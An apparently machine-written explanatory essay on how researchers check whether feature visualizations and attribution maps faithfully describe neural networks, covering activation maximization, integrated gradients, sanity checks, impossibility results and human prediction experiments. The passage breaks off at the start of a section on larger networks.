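# Validating feature visualizations and attribution diagrams on neural networks with known structure

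## Feature visualizations, attribution diagrams and what it means for them to be faithful

A neural network's behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on a body of examples. Training doesn't produce a description of how the network works, so researchers use feature visualizations and attribution diagrams to supply part of one. A feature visualization is a picture, or a set of real examples, meant to show what one part of a network responds to. An attribution diagram is meant to show which inputs or internal parts produced a particular output. Either can look convincing and be wrong, so a separate line of research tests whether they are accurate.

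A neural network can sort photographs into classes such as "ladybug" and "pineapple". Its input is a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, and its output is a score for each class. Layers of units lie between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results, and usually passes the total through a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input.

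Many image networks run the same detector at every position in the image, and the grid of activations it produces is called a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) represents a layer's activations as a cube, with two dimensions for position in the image and one for the channel. "Unit" can mean a single neuron or a whole channel. Reading the weights one by one is seldom practical. The four image networks that Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) examined in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* have about 4 million to 86 million weights each.

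### Activation maximization

Describing a unit by what excites it is an idea from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a light bar in certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents feature visualization methods as descendants of that experiment.

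One can run a large collection of images through a network and keep those that activate a given unit most strongly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, argued that it is unclear how many images to keep or how to combine them, and that inspection rarely shows which part of an image raised the activation. They proposed building an image that maximizes the activation instead, and named the technique activation maximization.

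The procedure rests on the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on image x. Start with an image of random noise, compute the gradient ∂f/∂x, and add a small multiple of it to the image:

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here η is the step size. Activation maximization then computes the gradient again for the new image and takes another step, stopping when the activation no longer rises or after a fixed number of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi took 1,000 steps. The arithmetic is much the same as in training, but activation maximization changes the input instead of the weights, which stay fixed.

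Searching for the image that most activates a unit requires a constraint on the image, even for the simplest unit. If a first-layer unit computes a plain weighted sum, doubling every pixel value doubles the sum, so no maximum exists. Erhan and colleagues therefore fixed the image's overall magnitude, rescaling it after each step to the average of the training data. For a first-layer unit, the best image is then a scaled copy of the unit's weights, so anyone can check it directly against the network. This check isn't possible for deeper layers. For those, the team restarted the search from nine different noise images and found that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for. The networks were small and were trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels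 wide. The agreement between restarts is evidence that the search is stable, but it doesn't show what else the unit responds to.

On larger image classifiers, following the gradient alone produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image made this way for the "bell pepper" output of a well-known classifier. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person would not recognize it as one. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) trace part of the problem to layers that skip positions or pool neighboring ones, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they say the cause is not fully understood. The noise also resembles adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them.

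The usual remedy is to maximize f(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman penalized large pixel values in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Other penalties discourage sharp differences between neighboring pixels, which suppresses noise but also real edges. Another constraint is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can build up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted by up to 16 pixels and rotated by up to 5 degrees. One can also search only among images that a second network, trained on photographs, can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear what came from the unit and what came from the second network.

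Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put this compromise into a formula. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images, and s(x) the activation it causes. Of all the distributions of images whose average activation reaches a chosen level, the one closest to natural images (by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions) is proportional to

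p(x) · exp(β s(x))

When β is zero, the samples are ordinary photographs. Raising β gives more weight to images that activate the unit strongly, and the samples look less like photographs. No value of β is the correct one, so a visualization reflects both the unit and the constraint. This is also true of current work. *SALVE* (2025) uses the same kinds of penalties and random transformations to visualize features found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents activations using a learned set of features.

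Researchers commonly show real images beside an optimized one because the two have opposite weaknesses. If a photograph of a bird on a branch strongly activates a unit, a viewer cannot tell from that photograph alone whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the activation. But such an image is an extreme case. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images for a network that predicts human brain activity. Their images for a face-selective region produced a predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did.

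A single optimized image may also show only one of the things a unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a unit whose optimized image suggested the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When they optimized several images to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture looked like the better description. The real images that activated the unit broadly fit that description, and they included a spoon with a fur-like color and texture.

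### Attribution maps

Activation maximization describes a unit across all inputs. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, scores how much each part of a single input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a sentence, contributes to the output.

Simonyan and colleagues derived the simplest version from a linear model, where the class score is S(x) = w·x + b and the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient:

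E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Each pixel in the map shows the largest absolute value across the three color channels. A single backward pass through the network computes all these values.

The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, which can differ greatly from how much the input's current value contributes to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. The output is 1 higher at x = 2 than at x = 0, and only x can have raised it. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient map assigns x an attribution of zero.

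Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The baseline stands for the absence of information; for photographs it is often a black image. With F for the network's output, the score of the i-th part of the input is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so its average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, as it should be. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

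Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, borrowed from the economics of cost sharing, averages over every order in which the inputs could change and gives each input half. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, which seems right, because we know exactly how min(x₁, x₂) works and the answers differ only in what they take "contribution" to mean. A test of attribution maps therefore needs a case in which every sensible meaning gives the same answer, such as an input that has no effect on the output.

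### Circuits and attribution graphs

A map over the input does not show what happens inside the network. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network made up of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature may be a single unit or a combination of units in one layer. One of their examples is a car detector that uses the outputs of wheel and window detectors.

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, the text given to a language model. Its nodes are mainly the features active on that prompt, plus the pieces of the prompt and the possible outputs. Its weighted arrows show how much one node contributes to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compute these graphs from a replacement model, a copy of the network with some layers swapped for more readable approximations. They warn that the copy may use different mechanisms from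 the original.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a display matches what the network computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that it must be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the display is to people. They say much of the literature confuses the two. As an example of where this would matter, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it.

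*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a saliency map's appearance is poor evidence that it is faithful. The paper compared the output of several saliency methods with that of an edge detector, a filter that marks the outlines in a photograph without using a trained network. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output. An outline of a bird can look like a good explanation of the label "bird" even if it doesn't reflect how the network chose that label.

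A display can also be faithful but useless to a reader. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a faithful circuit may be too large for anyone to understand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers systems in which one network describes activations in words and another reconstructs them from the description. The words could in principle become a code that allows perfect reconstruction but that no human can read.

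Usefulness to people is a third property, and it is the easiest to mistake for faithfulness because experiments can measure it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, which would improve their decisions, but none of the highlights would accurately describe the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that measuring faithfulness should not involve human judgments of an explanation's quality, because people would already have to understand the model to judge whether an explanation is faithful.

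### The missing answer key

Nobody has an independent account of the mechanism inside an ordinary trained network against which to check a feature visualization or attribution diagram. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) advise treating every description of a network component as a hypothesis, and say that interpretability researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

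When the correct attribution is unknown, the obvious ways to test a map have problems. One test deletes the pixels that the map scores highest and checks whether the class score drops. But Sundararajan and colleagues note that the score may drop only because the altered image is unlike the training data. Another test has people draw a box around the object and measures how much of the attribution falls inside. Sundararajan and colleagues give the counterexample of a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where the map also marks the leaf. The map may be wrong, or the network may use leaves to recognize butterflies. The test cannot distinguish these cases, because the box reflects what a person thinks the network should use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach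 through proxies with differing assumptions.

One of the two main ways around this problem is to change the network in a known way and see whether the display changes accordingly. For example, replacing the trained weights with random ones destroys whatever the network had learned, so a display of what it had learned should change too. This test doesn't require knowing what the original display should have looked like.

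The alternative is to use a network whose mechanism or relevant features are known independently of the method under test. A person can set the weights of a small network by hand or, as Sharkey and colleagues describe, compile a simple program into weights that carry it out exactly. The visualization or diagram can then be compared with what is known about the network. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that concentrating on small toy networks may encourage methods that fail on the larger ones people care about.

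Either approach works only if the display can fail the check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* expresses this as a requirement that the check be independent, meaning that the explanation method could not have adapted to it during training.

### What a pass or a failure proves

A check is necessary if every faithful display passes it, and sufficient if only faithful displays do. Most checks in this field are at best necessary. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, reason from a necessary check. Every method has invariances, which are changes to the network or the data that don't affect its output. If a task needs an explanation that depends on the learned weights, a method that gives the same map with random weights is unfit for that task, however good the map looks.

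Passing the randomization test supports a much weaker conclusion than failing it. A program that used a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and printed the resulting static would pass, because its picture would change completely whenever the weights changed, but the picture would explain nothing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) says of its own checks on measures of explanation quality that nobody should rely on a measure that fails, but that passing does not make a measure good. A necessary check can also be too weak to choose between methods. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the plain gradient and a modified version called guided backpropagation both passed a redesigned randomization test, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

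Failing a check is evidence of unfaithfulness only if faithfulness requires the property being checked. Suppose two networks give identical outputs on every input but compute them by different steps. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution map to be the same for both, arguing that credit for an output should not depend on how the network is put together. That requirement would be wrong for a circuit diagram, which is supposed to show the steps that differ.

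Matching a known mechanism is stronger evidence of faithfulness than changing when the weights change, because static would not match the mechanism. The evidence is still limited to one network and the inputs tried on it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a single counterexample can disprove faithfulness, while proving it might require checking the entire input space. They expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the computation and so loses information. They suggest that researchers stop calling methods "faithful" or "unfaithful" and instead ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and regions of input.

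## What a maximally activating image can and cannot reveal about a unit

Two units can share a maximizing image and still respond very differently to other images. Take images with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and allow every pair of values in the unit disc, where x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. Consider these two units:

f(x) = max(x₁, 0.9·x₂, 0)

g(x) = max(x₁, 0)

The units f and g both reach their maximum of 1 only at the point (1, 0). Both have a minimum of 0, which they reach at (−1, 0) and at many other points. Activation maximization therefore produces the same image for f and g, and a search for the least activating image can also produce the same image for both. But their outputs differ on more than a third of the disc. At (0, 1), for example, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.

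An ordinary network computes f when a pooling layer passes on the larger of two detectors' outputs and one detector has a slightly lower maximum than the other. If x₁ measured how much an image looked like a dog and x₂ how much it looked like a car, f would respond nearly as strongly to cars as to dogs, but its maximizing image would show only a dog. Trained networks contain units that respond to unrelated things. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) shows a channel of the image classifier ResNet50 that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and another that responds to both mattresses and race cars.

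The response to a maximizing image also limits how weak the response to nearby images can be. The outputs of f and g never change by more than the distance between two inputs, so every input within 0.2 of (1, 0) must give at least 0.8. This reasoning guarantees nothing about (0, 1), which is about 1.41 away. Similarly, a real unit must respond strongly to its maximizing image and to others close enough to it. How close depends on how steeply the unit's output can change. Adversarial examples show that a tiny change in an image can greatly change an image classifier's output, so the guaranteed neighborhood may be very small.

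### Predicting a unit's response from its extremes

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) developed a general theory of this problem in *Don't trust your eyes*. Someone who knows what a unit detects should be able to predict its response to a new image. The theory concerns when a visualization makes that prediction possible.

An image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit is a function f that assigns each image an activation between 0 and 1. The visualization consists of the least and most activating images, together with the activations they cause:

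Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

This is more than researchers have in practice, since a real search may stop at a local maximum. A decoder is any rule that uses these four items to predict the unit's activation on every possible image. It could be a formula, another network or a person looking at the pictures. Its error is the largest gap between the predicted and actual activation over all images.

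A decoder can ignore both pictures and predict the midpoint between f_min and f_max for every image. Its error never exceeds half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any decoder and any unit f, there is another unit f′ with exactly the same visualization, on which the decoder's error is at least half the range.

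The proof needs only two functions of a single pixel. Suppose x_min lies to the left of x_max. Let f₁ stay at f_min until halfway between them and then climb in a straight line to f_max. Let f₂ start climbing at x_min, reach f_max at the halfway point and stay there. The two functions have the same visualization, so a decoder must make the same prediction for both. But at the halfway point f₁ equals f_min and f₂ equals f_max, so any prediction there is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. By the same reasoning, any prediction for (0, 1) in the disc example is wrong by at least 0.45 for at least one of f and g.

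f₁ and f₂ also differ away from the halfway point. Averaged between x_min and x_max, the difference is half the range. Both functions are piecewise linear, and a large enough ReLU network can compute any such function exactly, so the theorem covers neural networks. The proof also covers trained networks in an idealized sense. For each of the two functions, Geirhos and colleagues construct a dataset on which that function is the best possible predictor, so perfect training on that dataset would produce it.

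A user cannot be sure of predicting even whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The same pair of functions shows this, because at the halfway point one is at its maximum and the other at its minimum.

### Which kinds of units are predictable

The more we know about a unit, the fewer functions fit its visualization. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis for increasingly restricted classes of functions. Within each class, the answer is the same for exact prediction and for prediction within a chosen error, so the table combines the two.

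| What the user already knows about f | Can the user predict f(x)? | Can the user tell whether f(x) is closer to f_max or f_min? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to the lowest possible expected error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is piecewise affine (made of straight or flat pieces) | No | No |
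| It is monotonic (never falls, or never rises, as pixel values go up) | No | No |
| It is convex (never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with two or more pixels | No | No |
| It is affine, with one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" here means the visualization comes with no guarantee, though a particular decoder may still be right about a particular unit. "Yes" is much stronger, since in those classes a decoder recovers the whole function without error.

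Some of the restrictions help a little. Convexity may reduce the unavoidable error from half the range to a quarter of it, but no further. A tight limit on the slope also helps. Both f₁ and f₂ make their entire climb in half the distance between x_min and x_max, so each needs twice the average slope between those points. If L is less than that, the pair no longer works as a counterexample. In the extreme case, where a unit must climb at the maximum slope over the entire range of inputs, only one function fits.

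The result for affine functions is surprising because a weighted sum is the simplest thing a unit can compute. Consider the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ of two pixels with values between 0 and 1. Both have their minimum, 0, at (0, 1) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 0), so a visualization can show the same two images for both. Yet at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. The ambiguity comes from limiting each pixel separately, which puts the best image at a corner of the square whatever the exact weights are. If the limit applies to the image's overall magnitude instead, as in the disc and in Erhan and colleagues' first-layer check, the best image is proportional to the weights and the function is recoverable. Units in deeper layers don't compute weighted sums of pixels, so changing the limit doesn't solve the problem for them.

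### How much a worst-case theorem implies about trained networks

The theorem proves that misleading cases exist, but not how often training produces them. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the cases are realistic because f₁ and f₂ are simple functions that ordinary training could learn, and because many similar pairs would also work. They leave the frequency as an open problem. Solving it would require knowing which functions training tends to find on realistic data, which learning theory is still far from explaining.

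People who see a unit's visualizations can do better than chance at picking which of two photographs activates it more strongly. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with the theorem, since a decoder, here the person, can happen to suit a particular unit. They add that a decoder that succeeds on some functions must fail on others with the same visualizations. More seriously, they say, nobody knows how to tell the two cases apart in advance. The failures matter less if training rarely produces the functions on which people fail, but the visualization gives no evidence of whether it does.

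The theorem also requires a prediction to be right for every possible arrangement of pixels, including static, while most researchers want to know about photographs. It leaves out what a person may know about how photographs look and what image networks usually learn. So I read the result, as its authors do, as ruling out a guarantee based on the extremes alone.

 Whether visualizations mislead in practice is a separate question, which needs evidence from trained networks.

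Geirhos and colleagues tested one prediction of the theory on 84 units of Inception-V1, an image classifier, and their results support the theory only slightly. If simpler functions are easier to predict, units that behave more like straight lines should be easier for people to interpret. For each unit, they ran activation maximization from 20 strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps had somewhat better interpretability scores in an earlier study with human participants (a rank correlation of −0.36). The correlation weakened over the full 512 steps, and a different measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02).

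Searching for several different images helps in the disc example. A search for f that starts near (0, 0.5) ends at (0, 1), which reveals the second peak. But Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ close to those peaks. The same limit applies to a display of the ten photographs that activate a unit most.

A maximally activating image also reveals little about what suppresses a unit. Suppose a unit subtracts the output of a car detector from that of a dog detector. Its maximally activating image contains a dog and no car, so a viewer can't tell whether a car would lower the activation or have no effect. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) addresses this with images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. Without the network's negative weights, the feature would wrongly activate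 on those images.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Someone who controls a network's design can make its feature visualizations misrepresent how its units respond to photographs. Most networks aren't designed to mislead in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also devised a check for ordinary ones. They reason that if a visualization explains how a network processes photographs, it and the relevant photographs should activate much the same units as they pass through the network.

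They applied the check to units in the last layer of Inception-V1 because the correct answer for those units is known. Each one is trained to respond to a single class in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For a hidden unit, nobody could say with the same confidence which photographs to compare.

The measure of similarity is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the activations in a layer from lowest to highest for each of two images, and then measures how well the rankings agree. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. At each layer the team computed three averages:

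- s_same, for two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- s_diff, for two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an airplane
- s_vis, for a photograph of a class and a feature visualization of that class

They then put the result on a scale where 0 is the similarity of photographs from different classes and 1 is the similarity of photographs from the same class:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

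Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sublayers, the largest with 802,816 activations. The team estimated that comparing every pair of images would take about 1,800 years, so they sampled ten random classes with ten visualizations each. They left out photographs that the network misclassified. They also smoothed the scores across neighboring layers, so the curve is more reliable for the general trend than for the value at any one layer.

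The score stayed close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a cat visualization resembled a photograph of a cat about as much as a photograph of a flower or a pizza did. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes photographs, and they recommend using the visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

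A feature visualization is meant to exaggerate, so a mismatch with natural images in early layers, which respond mostly to edges and textures, may not discredit it. A caricature can likewise show what makes a face recognizable without reproducing the skin texture of a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but reply that the mismatch continues into layers that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described as responding to parts of objects and to complex concepts. If a cat visualization showed the features the network uses to recognize cats, those layers should respond to it more as they do to an image of a cat than to an image of a pizza.

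This answer counts strongly against the idea that only texture differs, but the scale leaves some room for doubt. Photographs of cats and flowers have a lot in common simply because both are photographs, and the scale's zero point already includes that similarity. A visualization lacks much of it, so it could share some cat-specific activity with photographs of cats and still score zero, if the missing photographic qualities canceled the gain. Comparing cat visualizations with photographs of both airplanes and cats would separate the two effects, but none of the three comparisons does this. Even if such similarity exists, the network still processes the visualization along an unusual path.

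A reviewer of the paper asked whether visualizations fail only because they are unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models are roughly 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class remained far more similar to one another than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't account for the result. The visualizations may be much further from the training data than NINCO is, which would explain why they fail but wouldn't make them more reliable.

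The experiment covers one network, one visualization method and only output units. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks could give different results. The check is also separate from randomizing a network's weights.

### Newer visualization methods

Geirhos and colleagues asked developers of new visualization methods to run their check. *VITAL*, by Görgün and colleagues, is an interesting candidate because it looks for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real images, rather than one that maximizes activation.

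For a class unit, the procedure runs 50 random photographs of the class through the network. In each channel of several layers, it sorts the activations from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists over the photographs. It then adjusts a new image until the image's sorted activations match these averages. Sorting discards the positions of the activations, so the new image need not copy any photograph's layout. But an image that repeats the same eye thirty times would produce too many high values in the eye-detecting channels, so the procedure corrects the repetition.

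A hidden unit has no class label, so the reference images are the patches of photographs that activate it most. These can contain irrelevant material, such as the grass behind a bird whose beak activates the unit. Görgün and colleagues reduce the influence of this material by weighting each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, which they compute with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method. Any error in that attribution can carry over into the picture.

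*VITAL* compares its results with those of earlier methods, including MACO, a 2023 form of activation maximization that keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at the level of a typical photograph. ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of *VITAL*'s class images to the intended class, against 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, recognized the class in 66.6% of *VITAL*'s images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. *VITAL* also did best overall in two user studies, with 58 and 42 participants.

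These results show that the visualizations are recognizable, but they are weaker evidence that the visualizations are faithful. In one experiment, Görgün and colleagues contaminated the reference photographs with 20 images from other classes. CLIP's recognition rate for the visualizations fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet50 still put 99.9% of them in the intended class. So the reference photographs can change a visualization considerably without changing how the network classifies it.

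Görgün and colleagues also describe a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning. When they applied the relevance weighting to the class "agaric", a type of mushroom, the image kept little besides the cap and the color of the spores, which seemed to be what the network relied on. Without the weighting, the image showed a whole mushroom. They left the weighting out of their main class images.

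Images generated by *VITAL* activated a hidden unit more strongly than one of its 50 most activating photographs did about 56% of the time. The rate was about 31% for an older form of activation maximization and 26% for MACO. Images from these two older methods usually activated the unit less than the photographs did, which is odd for images made to maximize its activation. The methods may not have been working well in that setup.

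Görgün and colleagues do not report the layer-by-layer similarity check. Their closest result is a plot of the second-to-last layer, in which *VITAL*'s images of five dog breeds fall among the photographs of the right breed. This plot covers only one late layer, and even the standard visualizations of Inception-V1 became more similar to photographs in late layers. *VITAL* would probably score well in the other layers too, but a good score would be weaker evidence than usual, because the method adjusts each image until its activations resemble those of photographs, which is nearly what the check measures.

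Other recent methods use diffusion models, which turn noise into a realistic image in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce images that strongly activate chosen units. Zhou and colleagues object that this can find only what a prompt can express, and many features have no good description in words. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses no prompt. It adjusts the image slightly at each step to raise the feature's activation.

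EnergyDPS draws samples instead of searching for a single best image because, even with a good penalty for unnatural images, the most probable point in a space with many dimensions can be very unlike a typical one. For example, if every pixel varied independently around gray, the most probable image would be plain gray, but a random draw would practically never look like that.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 random features of DINOv3, a large image network, after tuning each method to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced it. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for MACO. EnergyDPS also scored better on automatic measures of image quality. None of these scores measures whether the images take the same route through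 the network as photographs do.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualization to a diffusion model, where a feature's activation also depends on the generation step. For one feature, the strongest visualization came from a step at which the feature was less often active, so the maximum was again a poor guide to typical behavior. The paper's "sanity checks" on early layers compare the appearance of its images with that of classic visualizations, which is a different test from the check on Inception-V1.

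No one appears to have published results of the similarity check for any of these newer methods. The check would be worth running because a failure would be informative, but it favors images that look like photographs, and real photographs pass automatically. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on pictures of cows in fields. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass the check, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

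## Whether visualizations help people predict a unit's response

Experiments with people can measure whether viewers draw the right conclusions from a visualization. If a visualization conveys what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should predict the unit's response to new images better than someone who hasn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

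utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The second term matters because people can often guess well without any explanation. An accuracy of 80% is unimpressive if people who saw no explanation reach 75%.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on units inside a network, using channels of Inception-V1. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very weakly. These reference images were either synthetic, made with Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's method, or photographs from ImageNet. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's range, and chose the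 one they thought activated it strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time.

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% with photographs. Without reference images, they chose correctly in close to 50% of trials. (The ± figures are two standard errors, roughly a 95% interval.) So the synthetic images helped, but less than the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner.

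In the second experiment, which had 23 participants, accuracy in the same format was 72 ± 4% with synthetic images and 91 ± 3% with photographs. Accuracy with synthetic images was ten points lower than in the first experiment, a larger drop than the error bars would suggest, so the earlier figure of 82% is probably too high. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 64 ± 5% with a synthetic image and 73 ± 4% with a photograph.

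Photographs may have had an advantage because the two images to choose between were also photographs. A participant can match a whole scene, such as a bird on a branch, without knowing which part of it the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is a fair reason to use the task as a test of prediction, but it doesn't show that participants learned what caused the activation.

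### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

A synthetic image is supposed to be better than a photograph at isolating the cause of an activation. To test this, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made two copies of photographs that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each copy with a plain square, 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it lowered it least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more strongly. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eye, and not to its whole face, should choose the copy with the eye visible.

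Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants, who saw either nine strongly activating reference images or none, depending on the condition. Two of the paper's authors also did the task as experts.

| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Synthetic images and photographs | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
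| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

The paper's abstract gives 68 ± 4% for synthetic images and the results section gives 67 ± 4%, but this discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusions. Different people took part in each online condition, so the error of the difference between two conditions is approximately the square root of the sum of their squared errors. Synthetic images beat no images by 7 ± √(4² + 3²) = 7 ± 5 points, so the true benefit is probably between 2 and 12 points. This is evidence that synthetic images help somewhat, but perhaps not much.

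Synthetic images and photographs differ by 0 ± 5 points. This gives no evidence that synthetic images are better, though either type could still have an advantage of a few points. The data are inconsistent with a ten-point advantage for photographs, like the one in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment. The lack of such a large advantage here would make sense if photographs did well in the earlier task partly because participants could match whole scenes.

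The intervals describe variation among participants, and the experiment covered only 18 units of one network. Accuracy was below chance for one unit and high for a few others, such as one that apparently responded to yellow and black. A different sample of units could have changed the averages.

Simple rules that use no visualizations did nearly as well as the participants. Always choosing the copy in which the square covers the less varied pixels gives 63% accuracy, and so does always choosing the copy that leaves more of the main object visible. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that visualizations improved on these rules by at most about four percentage points.

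*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a repeat of the task with 174 participants that compared four conditions, including Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's method and a control with no visualization. Both the condition and the network significantly affected the odds of a correct answer, so the result for one method on Inception-V1 may not hold for other methods and networks.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

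Larger networks could be easier to interpret because they have more units, so each unit may not have to respond to several unrelated things. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. About 30 people judged each unit.

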